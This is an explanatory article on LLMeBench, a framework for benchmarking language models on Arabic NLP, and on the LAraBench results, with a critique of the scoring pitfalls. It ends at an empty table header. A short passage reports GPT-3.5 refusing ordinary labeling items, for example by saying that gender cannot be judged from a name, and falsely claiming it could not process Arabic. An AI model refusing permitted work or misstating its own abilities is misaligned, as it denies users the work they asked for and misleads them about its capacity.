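# LLMeBench: a customizable framework for evaluating language models

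## What LLMeBench is and why it was built

LLMeBench is an open-source Python framework for testing large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. A user chooses a dataset, a task and a model, and the framework sends the data to the model, collects the replies and computes a score. Thirteen researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) in Doha built it, initially to test how well models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 handled Arabic. Dalvi, Hasanain and colleagues (2024) presented it in *LLMeBench* at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference held in Malta that March. The name stands for "LLM effectiveness Benchmarking", and its makers suggest pronouncing it "lemme bench".

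### Testing a model on a task

Sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, is one example of how a model is tested. The tester starts with a dataset such as ArSAS, a collection of Arabic tweets, each with a label assigned by human annotators, known as the gold label. The tester then writes a prompt, which consists of an instruction and the tweet to classify, and sends it to the model. The model may reply with the single word "positive" or with a whole sentence containing that word, so code has to turn the reply into a label that can be compared with the gold label, a step called post-processing. After all the tweets have been processed, a metric summarizes the comparisons in one number.

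The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of items the model got right. It misleads when one class dominates. If 90 of 100 tweets are neutral, a program that always answers "neutral" scores 90%. Many of the Arabic datasets therefore use macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. The F1 score for a class is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of items the model put in the class that belong there, and recall R is the share of items belonging to the class that the model found. With three classes, the program that always answers "neutral" has a macro-F1 of about 0.32, because its F1 is 0.95 on the neutral class and zero on the other two.

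A tester can prompt a model in two ways, neither of which changes the model itself. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only the instruction and the item, while few-shot prompting adds a small number of solved examples (three in 3-shot prompting). Researchers usually compare the results of both with a task-specific system, which is a model or program built or trained for that one task. Papers call the best published system the state of the art, or SOTA. The low end of the scale is the random baseline, the score expected from guessing.

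*LAraBench* (Abdelali, Mubarak and colleagues, 2024), the large study of Arabic for which QCRI first used the framework, reports all of these on ArSAS. Guessing scored a macro-F1 of 0.222, and BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, scored barely better at 0.251. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.550 and GPT-4 scored 0.569. Three examples raised GPT-4's score to 0.598. The best task-specific system scored 0.758. These models date from 2023 and the scores are now out of date, but nearly every LLMeBench result is presented in this form. GPT-4's 0.569 means little without the scores for guessing and for the best task-specific system.

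### The problem in 2023

After the launch of ChatGPT, many research groups wanted to know whether one general model could replace the specialised systems they had spent years building. English already had broad evaluations, notably Stanford's HELM, but Arabic had few systematic comparisons despite having plenty of datasets. (Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) later added an Arabic leaderboard to HELM.) On 24 May 2023, Abdelali, Mubarak and colleagues published *Benchmarking Arabic AI with Large Language Models*, a first attempt to fill this gap. It covered 33 tasks, 59 public datasets and 96 test set-ups, all zero-shot. Four days later, QCRI created the LLMeBench repository on GitHub.

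Running 96 set-ups poses practical problems. The datasets came from many research groups, as tab-separated tables, comma-separated tables or JSON files, and covered tasks from splitting words into their parts to translating dialects. The metrics also varied, because Abdelali and colleagues had to score each task as earlier work had in order to compare a model fairly with the best published system. They used accuracy for some tasks, several kinds of F1 for others, and word error rate or a correlation for still others.

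The strongest models ran on their owners' servers, and researchers could reach them only through an API, a programming interface that typically charges for use. API calls can time out, and restarting an interrupted run from the beginning means paying again for the items already done. The study came to about 296,000 data points. Abdelali and colleagues cite a limited budget as one reason they left out other closed models, and they kept most few-shot tests to three examples to limit API costs.

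Dalvi and colleagues judged that existing evaluation tools made users adapt their data to the tool. OpenAI's package required JSON files that followed a set template, and two others required the data to be on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. Tools that read only from a public site are of little use for some of the Arabic data, which can't be posted there. QCRI warns in the framework's documentation that it is not allowed to redistribute the files of certain datasets, so users have to get them from the original source. One of the dialect collections in the study was the institute's own.

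### The design goals

LLMeBench lets users replace every part of an evaluation. They can write their own loader for a dataset in any format, define their own task and metric, connect any model they can reach through an API, and write the instructions in any language. This should take little code, because the framework supplies the parts common to all experiments. It also caches each prompt and reply, so a second run calls the model only for items that failed the first time. If the post-processing turns out to be wrong, a researcher can correct the code and rescore the cached replies without calling the model again.

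LLMeBench can evaluate any model available through an API, whether a company's or one that the user has set up on a local machine. Dalvi and colleagues list this API requirement among the framework's limitations. The framework is also designed for datasets that fit entirely in the computer's memory, and it does not support cross-validation, in which researchers split a dataset several ways and test on each part in turn.

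Confidential data stay on the user's own machines only if the model runs there too. Dalvi and colleagues write that a custom loader can connect to the user's local server, "ensuring data privacy and security", and such a loader does spare the user from uploading a dataset to a public site. But each prompt contains the item to be processed, so a test of GPT-4 sends every text to the company that hosts it. The framework also supports locally hosted models, and QCRI hosted BLOOMZ and the Arabic model Jais on its own machines.

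### Who made it

Fahim Dalvi is the first author of the LLMeBench paper and Firoj Alam is the last, a position that often goes to a project's senior researcher. The paper lists both as contacts. Dalvi's staff page at HBKU, the university to which QCRI belongs, is titled *Mr. Fahim Dalvi* and lists him as a software engineer in QCRI's Arabic Language Technologies group. Alam is also the last author and sole contact for the Arabic study, *LAraBench*, and submitted its first preprint. *LAraBench* has seventeen authors, including all thirteen from the LLMeBench paper.

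The paper does not list who did what, but the code history gives some idea. Ecosyste.ms' *llmebench*, an entry in a public index of open-source software, lists 324 commits (saved changes to the code) by twelve people as of 19 May 2025. Alam made 104, Dalvi 78, Arid Hasan 48 and Maram Hasanain, the paper's second author, 29. In the last twelve months of that count, Hasan made 40 commits, Alam 34 and Dalvi 6, so Dalvi had made 72 and Alam 70 before then. Dalvi and Alam therefore seem to have shared the early work about equally, and Alam then continued with Hasan, who was not an author of the 2024 paper. Commits are a rough measure because some change much more code than others. Dalvi remained the listed maintainer of the installable package.

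### How it grew

Dalvi and colleagues first described LLMeBench in an August 2023 preprint, as a tool "initially developed to evaluate Arabic NLP tasks" (natural language processing), and planned to release the code. By the conference version, the code was public and the abstract no longer included that description. The number of ready-made prompts had roughly doubled, from 140 to about 300.

LLMeBench gained support for images on 21 July 2024, with experiments for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Sonnet model. On 12 August 2024 QCRI published versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1, which let users install the framework with a single command. Version 1.1.0 came out on 26 January 2025. Its page on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, gives a count of 66 datasets. A month later QCRI raised the count to 80 in the project's README (copied on Ecosyste.ms), after adding spoken and multilingual question answering,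 propaganda detection, and hateful and propagandistic memes.

| Date | Source | Tasks | Datasets | Languages | Models or providers | Ready-made material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Dalvi and colleagues, preprint | 31 | 53 | 11 | 3 models | 140 prompts |
| March 2024 | Dalvi and colleagues, conference paper | 31 | 53 | 12 | 4 providers | about 300 prompts |
| January 2025 | PyPI | 34 | 66 | 16 | 7 providers | 800 assets |
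| February 2025 | Ecosyste.ms | 34 | 80 | 16 | 7 providers | about 800 assets |

In LLMeBench, an asset is a file that specifies the dataset, model, task, prompt and post-processing for one experiment. Testing one dataset with five models therefore requires at least five assets, which explains most of the growth in their number. Before the installable package existed, QCRI's *LLMeBench* page on GitHub advertised 200 assets, and Dalvi and colleagues put the number at about 300 on their conference poster. The number then more than doubled in under a year, while the number of tasks rose from 31 to 34, as the framework added models and data for much the same kinds of problem. The totals also look rounded and manually updated, since the figure stayed at 800 when 14 datasets were added in February 2025.

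In August 2025, the software index listed version 1.1.0 as the newest release of LLMeBench, and there is no sign of a later one. The last code change the index recorded was on 20 June 2025. The survey *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025) credits *LAraBench* with pioneering systematic tests of LLMs on Arabic, and also covers newer benchmarks such as BALSAM, which has 78 tasks.

### Is it as easy as promised?

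LLMeBench's developers promoted it mainly as easy to use. In the preprint, Dalvi and colleagues wrote that a user could add a new dataset "in less than 10 minutes". The conference version replaces this with the claim that evaluating a model on a given dataset and task takes "less than 20 lines of code". The team measured neither with users. The paper's evaluation section counts the tasks, datasets and models the group had run through the framework, but reports no participants, timings or comparison with doing the same job in another tool. Alam's *Benchmarking LLMs Made Easy with LLMeBench*, a promotional post for version 1.1.0, repeats that the tool saves time and effort, again without figures.

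Readers can at least check the claim about code against the asset template that Dalvi and colleagues print. Its fixed parts take eight lines, which leaves about ten for the prompt wording and the post-processing. That is believable for a simple classification task if the loader, model connection and metric already exist. A dataset in an unusual format needs its own loader with at least three functions, which adds to the line count.

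Line counts also leave out much of the work. For each task, Abdelali and colleagues tried several prompts before settling on one that performed reasonably, and they weren't looking for the best one. Their post-processing for part-of-speech tagging had to recognise "preposition", "P" and "PRP" as the same answer. Code like that is short, but a researcher can write it only after reading many model replies.

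A record of outsiders using the framework would settle the matter. Dalvi and colleagues mentioned "many community contributions" on their poster, but of the twelve people in the commit count of May 2025, ten had co-written the paper and the other two, Hasan and Mohamed Bayan Kmainasi, had written papers with Alam. Getting started has become simpler. Early users had to copy the repository, create a data folder and unzip ArSAS into it by hand. Since the packaged release, three short commands fetch the software, the assets and the dataset, and a fourth runs the random baseline. Nobody has reported testing whether a newcomer can then add a dataset in ten minutes.

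## How an evaluation runs, step by step

LLMeBench divides an evaluation among four modules: Dataset, Asset, Model Provider and Evaluation. A fifth component, the Benchmark Driver, runs them in order and passes the data between them as Python dictionaries, which are sets of named values. For example, each of the 4,213 tweets in the test set of the ArSAS sentiment dataset goes through the modules in the same order.

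### From tweet to score

The Dataset module loads the file and turns each tweet into a dictionary with at least two entries, "input" for the text and "label" for the gold label. The asset combines the text with an instruction to make the prompt, and the Model Provider sends the prompt to a model such as GPT-4. The asset then extracts the label "Negative" from a reply such as "The sentiment of this tweet is negative." After the last tweet, the Evaluation module computes the score.

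Each module consists of a few Python functions. Dalvi and colleagues specify which ones a user must write to add a new dataset, model, metric or experiment:

| Module | Functions | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | `metadata`, `load_data`, `get_data_sample` | Describe the dataset's source and languages; return all items as a list; return one item as a specimen of the format |
| Asset | `config`, `prompt`, `post_process` | Name the dataset, task, model and settings; build the prompt; turn the reply into a label |
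| Model Provider | `prompt`, `summarize_response` | Send the prompt to the API; extract the useful part of the raw reply |
| Evaluation | `evaluate` | Take the gold and predicted labels as two lists and return one or more named scores |

Two of the functions are named `prompt`. The one in the asset writes the text, and the one in the Model Provider sends it.

Most experiments need only a new asset. The framework comes with four generic loaders, including ones for Hugging Face datasets, CSV files and JSON files, and with scoring code for common types of task such as classification and regression. A simplified asset for ArSAS might look like this:

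```python
LABELS = [...]   # the sentiment labels in the dataset

def config():
    return {"dataset": ArSASDataset,
            "task": SentimentTask,
            "model": OpenAIModel}

def prompt(input_sample):
    return ("Classify the tweet. Answer with one of: "
            + ", ".join(LABELS) + "\n" + input_sample)

def post_process(response):
    reply = get_text(response).lower()
    for label in LABELS:
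        if label.lower() in reply:
            return label
    return None
```

Here `get_text` stands for the line or two that extract the text from OpenAI's reply. A real prompt also has to follow the format that the model's API expects. The post-processing checks the reply for each label in list order and returns the first one it finds. This works for "The sentiment of this tweet is negative," but if "Positive" comes first in the list, it returns the wrong label for "Negative, not positive." GPT-4's correct answer would then be scored as an error.

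The Model Provider also holds the model's settings, including temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. LLMeBench sets temperature to zero by default, so the model picks the most likely word every time and repeated runs give much the same replies. This setting can't keep replies consistent if the company changes the model. Abdelali and colleagues therefore recorded the exact versions they tested, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314, and warned that other versions may perform differently.

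### The command and its output

A single command starts a run:

```
python -m llmebench --filter '*ArSAS*' --limit 10 assets/ results/
```

The last two entries are the folder that holds the assets and the folder for the results. PyPI's *A Flexible Framework for Accelerating LLMs Benchmarking*, the page that carries the documentation for version 1.1.0, explains the options:

- `--filter` selects assets by name. The pattern above matches every asset with "ArSAS" in its name. Without a filter, the framework runs the entire benchmark, which is an expensive slip in a folder of several hundred assets if some of them call paid models.
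- `--limit 10` restricts the run to the first ten items, as a cheap check that everything works. The ten are not a random sample, so their score means little if the file is sorted by class.
- `--n_shots 3` asks for three solved examples in each prompt. The default is zero, which runs only zero-shot assets. Any higher number runs only few-shot assets, so a comparison of the two takes two commands.
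- `--ignore_cache` turns off both the loading and the saving of stored replies.

Users supply their API keys separately, as environment variables or in a file that they name with `--env`.

The random baseline is a complete run that tests the installation for free. Dalvi and colleagues provide its asset, `ArSAS_random.py`, which replaces the model with a random guesser. The guesses go through the same modules as GPT-4's replies would.

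The framework creates a subfolder of results for each asset, and few-shot results go into a further folder with a name such as `3_shot`. The files are:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `all_results.json` | A summary for all assets that share the results folder |
| `results.json` | The scores for one asset, with the number of processed and failed items |
| `n.json` (one per item, where n is its position in the dataset) | The input, the full prompt, the full reply and the label after post-processing |
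| `summary.jsonl` | Every input with a short form of the reply and the final label |
| `summary_failed.jsonl` | The inputs that got no successful reply, with the reason |

A researcher who doubts a score can start with the numbered files. Each one holds the model's reply and the label the code extracted from it, so the researcher can easily tell whether the model or the post-processing made a given mistake.

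### How the framework picks examples

In a few-shot test, the asset's `prompt` function also receives solved examples. The framework selects them from a training set that the user names. It makes a new selection for each test item, so a 3-shot run on ArSAS involves 4,213 selections of three examples each. Abdelali and colleagues had to leave several tasks out of their few-shot tests because the datasets had no public training set.

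LLMeBench picks three training tweets as examples using maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a rule that Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein published in 1998 for ordering documents and producing summaries. MMR favours examples that resemble the test tweet but differ from each other. The three tweets most similar to the test tweet may be almost identical to one another, in which case the second and third would add little.

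To measure similarity, a multilingual model first converts each tweet into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The similarity of two tweets is then the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. MMR chooses examples one at a time. At each step it takes the candidate d with the highest value of

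λ·sim(d, q) − (1 − λ)·max sim(d, s)

where q is the test item and s runs over the examples chosen so far. The first term rewards similarity to the test tweet. The second is a penalty for similarity to whichever chosen example is closest. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

Suppose that λ is 0.5 and there are three candidates. A has a similarity of 0.90 to the test tweet, B has 0.88 and C has 0.70. Nothing has been chosen yet, so there is no penalty and A comes first. B is nearly a copy of A, with a similarity of 0.95 to it, while C's similarity to A is only 0.20. The scores for second place are:

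- B: 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.035
- C: 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25

C therefore comes second, although B is closer to the test tweet. With λ at 1, there would be no penalty and B would rank ahead of C. The two candidates tie at a λ of about 0.81, so B ranks ahead only when λ strongly favours similarity.

Dalvi and colleagues use the selection code from LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models. By default, LangChain's *MaxMarginalRelevanceExampleSelector* fetches 20 examples and then reranks them. In LangChain's general search function, *max_marginal_relevance_search*, λ defaults to 0.5. In a large training set, more than 20 tweets may be closer to the test tweet than C is, in which case C never reaches the reranking, however different it is from A.

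The formula also doesn't account for labels, so all three examples may be negative tweets, which may bias the model toward that label. QCRI describes its support for example selection as preliminary and plans to add other methods, including random selection and selection by class. If the training set contains a near-copy of the test tweet, such as a retweet, MMR will select it first, and the prompt will then contain the answer.

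LLMeBench computes the embeddings and chooses all the examples while it loads the data, before it sends anything to the model. Users who want a different measure of similarity can substitute their own embedding model.

### Caching and retries

When an API call times out or exceeds the provider's per-minute request limit, LLMeBench waits and tries again, and the user can configure how it does so. If the call still fails, the driver has no reply to store for that item.

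The cache lets a second run skip calls that have already succeeded. If 100 of the 4,213 calls for ArSAS fail, the rerun makes only those 100. Similarly, after a trial of ten tweets with `--limit`, a full run needs only the other 4,203 calls.

The cache saves more calls when the mistake is in the post-processing. Correcting the "Negative, not positive" error and rescoring requires no new calls, while five rounds of such corrections would require 21,065 without the cache. Dalvi and colleagues point out that models phrase their answers differently, so this kind of correction is a normal part of adding a model.

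### Failed calls, unreadable replies and changed prompts

The score depends on how the framework treats items that never get a reply. According to the documentation on PyPI, `results.json` includes the number of failed items, but whether the framework counts them as wrong answers or leaves them out of the calculation is not documented there. Suppose 100 calls fail and the model labels 2,600 of the other 4,113 tweets correctly. Its accuracy is 63.2% if the failures are left out and 61.7% if they count as errors. That 1.5-point gap is enough to change the order of two similar models. It is safest to rerun until no items fail, or else to report the number of failures with the score.

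Rerunning may not help if the failures have a common cause. For example, a company's content filter might block hateful tweets every time. Leaving those items out would remove a particular kind of tweet from the test, so the model would be scored on an easier or harder dataset than the original.

A call can also succeed but return a reply without a usable label. If GPT-4 answers "I cannot determine the sentiment", for example, the outline above finds no label and returns `None`. The reply is cached, so a rerun won't query the model again. According to the documentation, `summary_failed.jsonl` lists inputs without a successful response, so this input shouldn't appear there. To find such cases, the researcher has to look for empty labels in `summary.jsonl`.

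The effect of an empty label on the score depends on the `evaluate` function. Accuracy counts it as an error, provided the function keeps it. For macro-F1, some scoring code treats every distinct value in the true and predicted labels as a class, including the empty one, and gives that extra class an F1 of zero. With three real classes averaging 0.60, the result falls to 1.80 / 4 = 0.45, even if only one reply in the dataset was unreadable. Replacing empty labels with a default such as "Neutral" avoids the extra class, but it counts an unreadable reply as correct whenever the tweet is neutral.

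Tasks that need a label for every word are harder still. In named-entity recognition, where the model marks the names of people and places, Abdelali and colleagues found that models wrote "PER-B" where the dataset has "B-PER", so the code had to swap the two parts. Models also added or left out words. One missing word shifts all the later labels by one position, so a simple comparison marks correct labels as wrong.

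Changing the prompt while old replies are in the cache carries the most risk, because the error may go unnoticed. Dalvi and colleagues write that on a rerun the framework loads the stored reply for any item that has one. Neither the paper nor the documentation mentions a check that the prompt is still the same, and the documented file names depend on the asset and the item's position, not on the prompt's wording. If a researcher rewrites the instruction in an asset and runs the command again, the framework may therefore score replies to the old prompt and give the same score as before.

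The same caution applies if a dataset file has gained or lost a line, since item 17 may now be a different tweet. It also applies if a 3-shot run uses a new training set, because the results still go into the `3_shot` folder.

One remedy is `--ignore_cache`, but it also stops the framework from saving the new replies, so correcting the post-processing later would mean paying for every call again. Using a new results folder, or copying the asset under a new name, avoids the old replies while still saving the new ones. To find out which prompt produced an existing score, a researcher can look in any of the numbered files.

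### Models on the user's own machines

To test an open model locally, the user runs it in a separate program that offers an API. LLMeBench supports two such programs, FastChat and Petals.

Setting up FastChat takes three steps. The user starts a controller, which coordinates the system, then a worker, which runs the model on a graphics processor, and finally a server with an OpenAI-style interface. The user then gives LLMeBench the server's address through environment variables. The worker can also run on vLLM, a faster engine that processes several prompts together. FastChat puts each prompt into the model's chat template, the format its developers used in training. Evaluation tools differ in their use of chat templates.

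Petals lets several machines share one large model. QCRI used it for BLOOMZ, which has 176 billion parameters. Even at 8 bits (one byte) each, the parameters alone need about 176 gigabytes of memory, more than a single graphics processor of the time could hold. Jais, with 13 billion parameters at 32 bits each, needs about 52 gigabytes.

### Technical limits

The limits that Dalvi and colleagues list follow from this design. The framework needs an API because the Model Provider only sends prompts and receives replies. It needs the whole dataset in memory because `load_data` returns a complete list. This works for 4,213 tweets but could be a problem for a very large collection. Dalvi and colleagues suggest loading items in portions as a possible future improvement.

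LLMeBench lacks cross-validation, which mainly affects comparisons with earlier work. A zero-shot test involves no training, so a researcher can run it on the whole dataset. But if the best published system reports an average over five splits, a fair few-shot comparison has to use the same splits and draw its examples only from the training part of each. The user would have to set up five runs and average the scores by hand.

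Dalvi and colleagues also built the framework around one prompt and one reply per item. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in several steps and uses tools such as a web browser, doesn't fit this pattern. A user could write a Model Provider whose `prompt` function runs all the steps and returns only the final answer. The standard cache would then store the whole run as a single reply, so a failure at any step would mean restarting the item. The `evaluate` function receives only two lists of labels, which is enough to compare final answers. To check whether an agent had edited the right file or booked the right flight, the user would have to write more code to inspect the result of its actions.

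## What LAraBench measured with it

LAraBench combines 33 tasks and 61 datasets into 98 test set-ups. Abdelali and colleagues report about 296,000 data points, 46 hours of speech and 30 sentences for speech synthesis. For text, they tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and two open models, BLOOMZ and Jais-13b-chat. They ran BLOOMZ on nearly all the datasets, but Jais-13b-chat only on translation and seven other datasets. For speech recognition, they tested OpenAI's Whisper and Google's Universal Speech Model (USM). Among the text models, only GPT-4 received few-shot prompts. The instructions were in English, except in one side experiment.

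Abdelali and colleagues computed the random baselines themselves and took most scores for task-specific systems from earlier papers.

LAraBench seems to have also served as the test of LLMeBench. Dalvi and colleagues report testing the framework on 31 tasks, 53 datasets and 90 set-ups. Those figures match LAraBench's totals without its two speech tasks and eight speech datasets, and both papers give the same number of data points. LAraBench's tables also add up to 90 set-ups, with 48 text datasets and 42 translation test sets, most of them for a single city or country. Dalvi and colleagues cite LAraBench as a use of the framework but don't say that the two sets of figures describe the same work. If the figures do, nearly all the testing behind the claim that the framework works in any language was on Arabic.

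### GPT-4 against task-specific systems

The table gives five of the results. Higher is better for all of them.

| Task and dataset | Metric | Random baseline | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, 3-shot | Task-specific system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (ArSAS) | Macro-F1 | 0.222 | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.758 |
| Propaganda techniques in tweets | Micro-F1 | 0.139 | 0.472 | 0.537 | 0.649 |
| Factuality of COVID-19 tweets | Weighted F1 | 0.582 | 0.485 | 0.491 | 0.831 |
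| Question answering (ARCD) | F1 | 0.085 | 0.705 | 0.704 | 0.613 |
| Word segmentation (WikiNews) | Accuracy | 0.272 | 0.252 | 0.927 | 0.990 |

Excluding translation, 47 text datasets have a score from a task-specific system. GPT-4 beat that score on 10 of them without examples, and on 13 when counting the better of its two scores. The wins include both sentence-similarity datasets, three of the four question-answering datasets, and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 lost on every task that required an answer for each word, such as tagging parts of speech or reducing words to their dictionary form. It scored 0.397 on reducing words to their dictionary form, against 0.973 for the task-specific system.

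On the COVID-19 tweets, GPT-4 did worse than guessing, while BLOOMZ, usually the weakest model, reached a weighted F1 of 0.749. BLOOMZ may have scored well by choosing the most common class almost every time, since weighted F1 gives that class the most weight.

Some of GPT-4's wins are small. It beat the best system at separating subjective from objective sentences by 0.745 to 0.730, but the test has only 297 sentences, so the gap amounts to four or five sentences. The size of a win also depends on the system chosen for comparison. For ARCD, Abdelali and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a best score of 0.501 in their May 2023 preprint and 0.613 in the published paper, which cuts GPT-4's lead by more than half.

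Jais averaged 0.429 on the seven datasets it was tested on, ahead of BLOOMZ (0.391) but well behind GPT-3.5 (0.582) and GPT-4 (0.663). It beat GPT-3.5 at question answering. It did worst relative to the other models at sorting news posts by topic, where it scored 0.195 and put most political posts under "crime, war, and conflict".

### Dialects and speech

Abdelali and colleagues conclude that the models handle dialects less well than Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Their translation results support this mainly for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. The fairest comparison comes from MADAR, a collection of the same 2,000 sentences in Modern Standard Arabic and the dialects of 25 cities. The scores are in BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the short word sequences in a translation match those in a human translation.

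| Translated into English from | GPT-4 | Task-specific system |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 37.7 | 43.4 |
| Nile dialects (Egypt, Sudan) | 37.9 | 35.2 |
| Gulf dialects | 36.2 | 32.5 |
| Levantine dialects | 35.2 | 32.5 |
| Maghrebi dialects | 27.8 | 23.1 |

GPT-4 beat the older translation system on all four dialect groups and lost to it only on the standard language. It did much worse at telling dialects apart, scoring a macro-F1 of 0.243 on tweets from 18 countries, against 0.600 for the best system.

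LAraBench measured speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. USM's rate was 15.7% on broadcasts mostly in the standard language, 22.1% on Egyptian speech and 51.2% on Moroccan speech. The task-specific system had lower rates of 11.4%, 21.4% and 44.1%, but it also made the most errors on Moroccan speech. Whisper's largest version did far worse, with 89.4% on Moroccan speech, and its smallest version reached 135.2%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

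Abdelali and colleagues also report "few-shot" results for Whisper, but these involved training the model further on two hours of speech. The extra training lowered the large version's error rate on Egyptian Arabic from 55.6% to 44.6%.

### How the set-up changed the scores

Solved examples in the prompt helped most with word segmentation. Arabic attaches words such as "and", "the" and "for" to the word that follows, and the task is to split them off. With an early prompt, the model cut words into fragments unrelated to grammar, and even with the final zero-shot prompt GPT-4 scored below the random baseline. Adding three examples raised its accuracy from 0.252 to 0.927. Three examples can hardly teach a model Arabic word structure, so GPT-4 probably had that knowledge already and learned from the examples where this dataset splits words and how to write the result.

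Examples can also convey what a label means. The zero-shot prompt for offensive language only asked whether a sentence was offensive. Models flagged tweets in which people described their own state of mind or repeated a proverb, which the annotators had not labeled offensive. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 0.623 to 0.874.

But adding examples to the prompt often made results worse. Of the 42 datasets on which GPT-4 was tested with no examples and with three, the examples improved the result on 27 and worsened it on 15. On WikiNews, for instance, part-of-speech accuracy fell from 0.479 to 0.367. Abdelali and colleagues also tried larger numbers of examples on seven datasets, and the average score rose from 0.656 with none to 0.688 with three, 0.700 with five and 0.721 with ten. Scores on individual tasks changed less steadily, and the score for sorting news posts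 fell from 0.667 to 0.594 with three examples, then reached 0.723 with ten.

Native speakers wrote Arabic versions of the zero-shot instructions for the same seven datasets. The average score hardly changed, from 0.656 with English instructions to 0.664 with Arabic ones, because gains on some datasets largely offset losses on others. News sorting gained 0.072, while question answering lost 0.051.

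The preprint and the published paper differ even more. GPT-3.5's accuracy at tagging parts of speech in WikiNews is 0.810 in the preprint but 0.231 in the published paper, which doesn't explain the change. Both figures are for the same 400 sentences and a model of the same name. Its BLEU score on one set of 1,000 Levantine sentences rose from 3.1 to 18.6, while its sentiment score stayed at 0.550. A different prompt or different post-processing could explain such changes. So could a different version of the model, since the preprint doesn't give the exact version. A citation of GPT-3.5's tagging accuracy is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the preprint or the published paper.

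### Replies that were hard to score

Besides swapping entity tags, models sometimes returned too many or too few labels for a sentence. In the preprint, Abdelali and colleagues describe removing the extra labels or filling in missing ones with the label for "not a name". This corrects the number of labels, but if the model skipped a word, the labels after it are still out of position.

In the propaganda task, the model had to choose techniques from a fixed list, but it sometimes gave incomplete names or techniques that weren't on the list. GPT-3.5 gave answers such as "dz (algeria)" when asked for only a two-letter country code. In other cases it replied that nobody can determine a person's gender from a name alone, or that it couldn't process Arabic, although it processed it for other items in the same dataset. BLOOMZ produced nothing usable on most of the word-level tasks. When asked to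 add vowel marks, it returned part of the input without any.

Abdelali and colleagues used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service, whose content filter blocked some prompts, so those prompts got no reply. They mention "filtering of the evaluation dataset" as one result of these problems, but don't say how many items they removed. The scores for hate speech and adult content may therefore leave out some of the most extreme tweets.

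### Where the text and the tables disagree

Several statements in the published paper don't match its own tables:

- **GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.** The text has GPT-4 ahead "across all tasks". Without examples, GPT-3.5 did better on 8 of the 48 datasets, though two of the gaps are only 0.001. The clearest case is detecting factual claims, at 0.703 against 0.587, where GPT-4 was still behind with three examples (0.686).
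- **Translation averages.** Three of the averages are under the wrong models, which makes Jais look like the best of the four. Recalculated from the rows above them, they are 24.1 for GPT-3.5, 23.6 for GPT-4, 22.6 for Jais and 19.4 for BLOOMZ.
- **Arabic instructions.** The text counts three wins, two losses and a tie, which makes only six datasets. The table has three wins and four losses, one of them by just 0.005.
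- **Segmentation.** The text gives 6.3% as GPT-4's zero-shot gap to the task-specific system. That is the gap with three examples. Without them it is 73.8 points.
- **Dialects.** As evidence of weakness on dialects, the text cites tagging accuracies of 0.367 for the standard language and 0.323 for dialects. Those are GPT-4's 3-shot scores. Its zero-shot scores run the other way, at 0.479 and 0.511.
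- **Personal attributes.** The text credits GPT-4 with beating the best system at mapping user locations to countries. It lost there, 0.735 to 0.881, and won on gender instead.

None of this changes the main result that task-specific systems usually performed best, but the tables are more reliable than the text around them.

### Had GPT-4 seen the test data?

Most of the datasets had been public for years, so GPT-4's training data may have included the test items and their answers. To check, Abdelali and colleagues used Golchin and Surdeanu's 2023 method. They gave GPT-4 the name of a dataset, the split (such as training), and one item with its label, and asked for the matching second piece exactly as it appears in the dataset. An exact or near-exact match would suggest contamination. GPT-4 reproduced nothing from the nine datasets they tested, which included ArSAS.

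LAraBench concludes from this that it is hard to tell whether the datasets were in the training data, and also that they were not, but only the first conclusion follows. A model that recites a test item was almost certainly trained on it, but a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it word for word. It may also fail to link a tweet in its training data to the name of the dataset. XQuAD, one of the nine datasets, is a professional translation of English questions and answers, so a model trained on the English originals could have an advantage even if its training data contained none of the Arabic test sentences.

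The datasets released after September 2021, when the models' training data ended, are better evidence. QCRI created the subjectivity dataset at the end of 2022, so GPT-4 could not have seen its labels, but it still matched the best system on that dataset. Four tasks on COVID-19 tweets also date from 2022, although the tweets may have been online earlier.

The Bible translations were not among the nine datasets. In the preprint, Abdelali and colleagues called them contaminated, because GPT-3.5 added text that wasn't in the Arabic. When given a verse asking who is greatest in the kingdom of heaven, the model also added what looks like a section heading from a published Bible. In the published paper, they call this behaviour hallucination.

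### GPTAraEval

The closest study from the same period is *GPTAraEval*, which Khondaker and colleagues published in 2023. According to Abdelali and colleagues, it tested ChatGPT on 44 tasks and 60 datasets and compared it with BLOOMZ and two Arabic models trained for the tasks. It used human judges as well as automatic scores, and added GPT-4 for a few tasks to compare standard Arabic with dialects. Abdelali and colleagues describe their 33 tasks as the widest coverage of any such benchmark, although their comparison table lists 44 for *GPTAraEval*.

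*GPTAraEval* sampled only 200 items from each test set. If a model gets 70% of 200 items right, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. On the 4,213 tweets of ArSAS, it would be about 1.4 points. LAraBench is therefore better at detecting small differences on its large datasets, but it has little or no advantage on its smallest, such as the 250 sentence pairs for similarity. It also covers speech, which *GPTAraEval* does not.

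### What newer models score

*AraReasoner* (Hasanaath, Alansari and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and o4-mini on 15 Arabic tasks. Four of its test sets also appear in LAraBench. The paper also fine-tuned smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, by training them further on examples of the task.

| Test set | GPT-4 in LAraBench, better score | Best prompted model in *AraReasoner* | Fine-tuned 14B model |
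|---|---|---|---|
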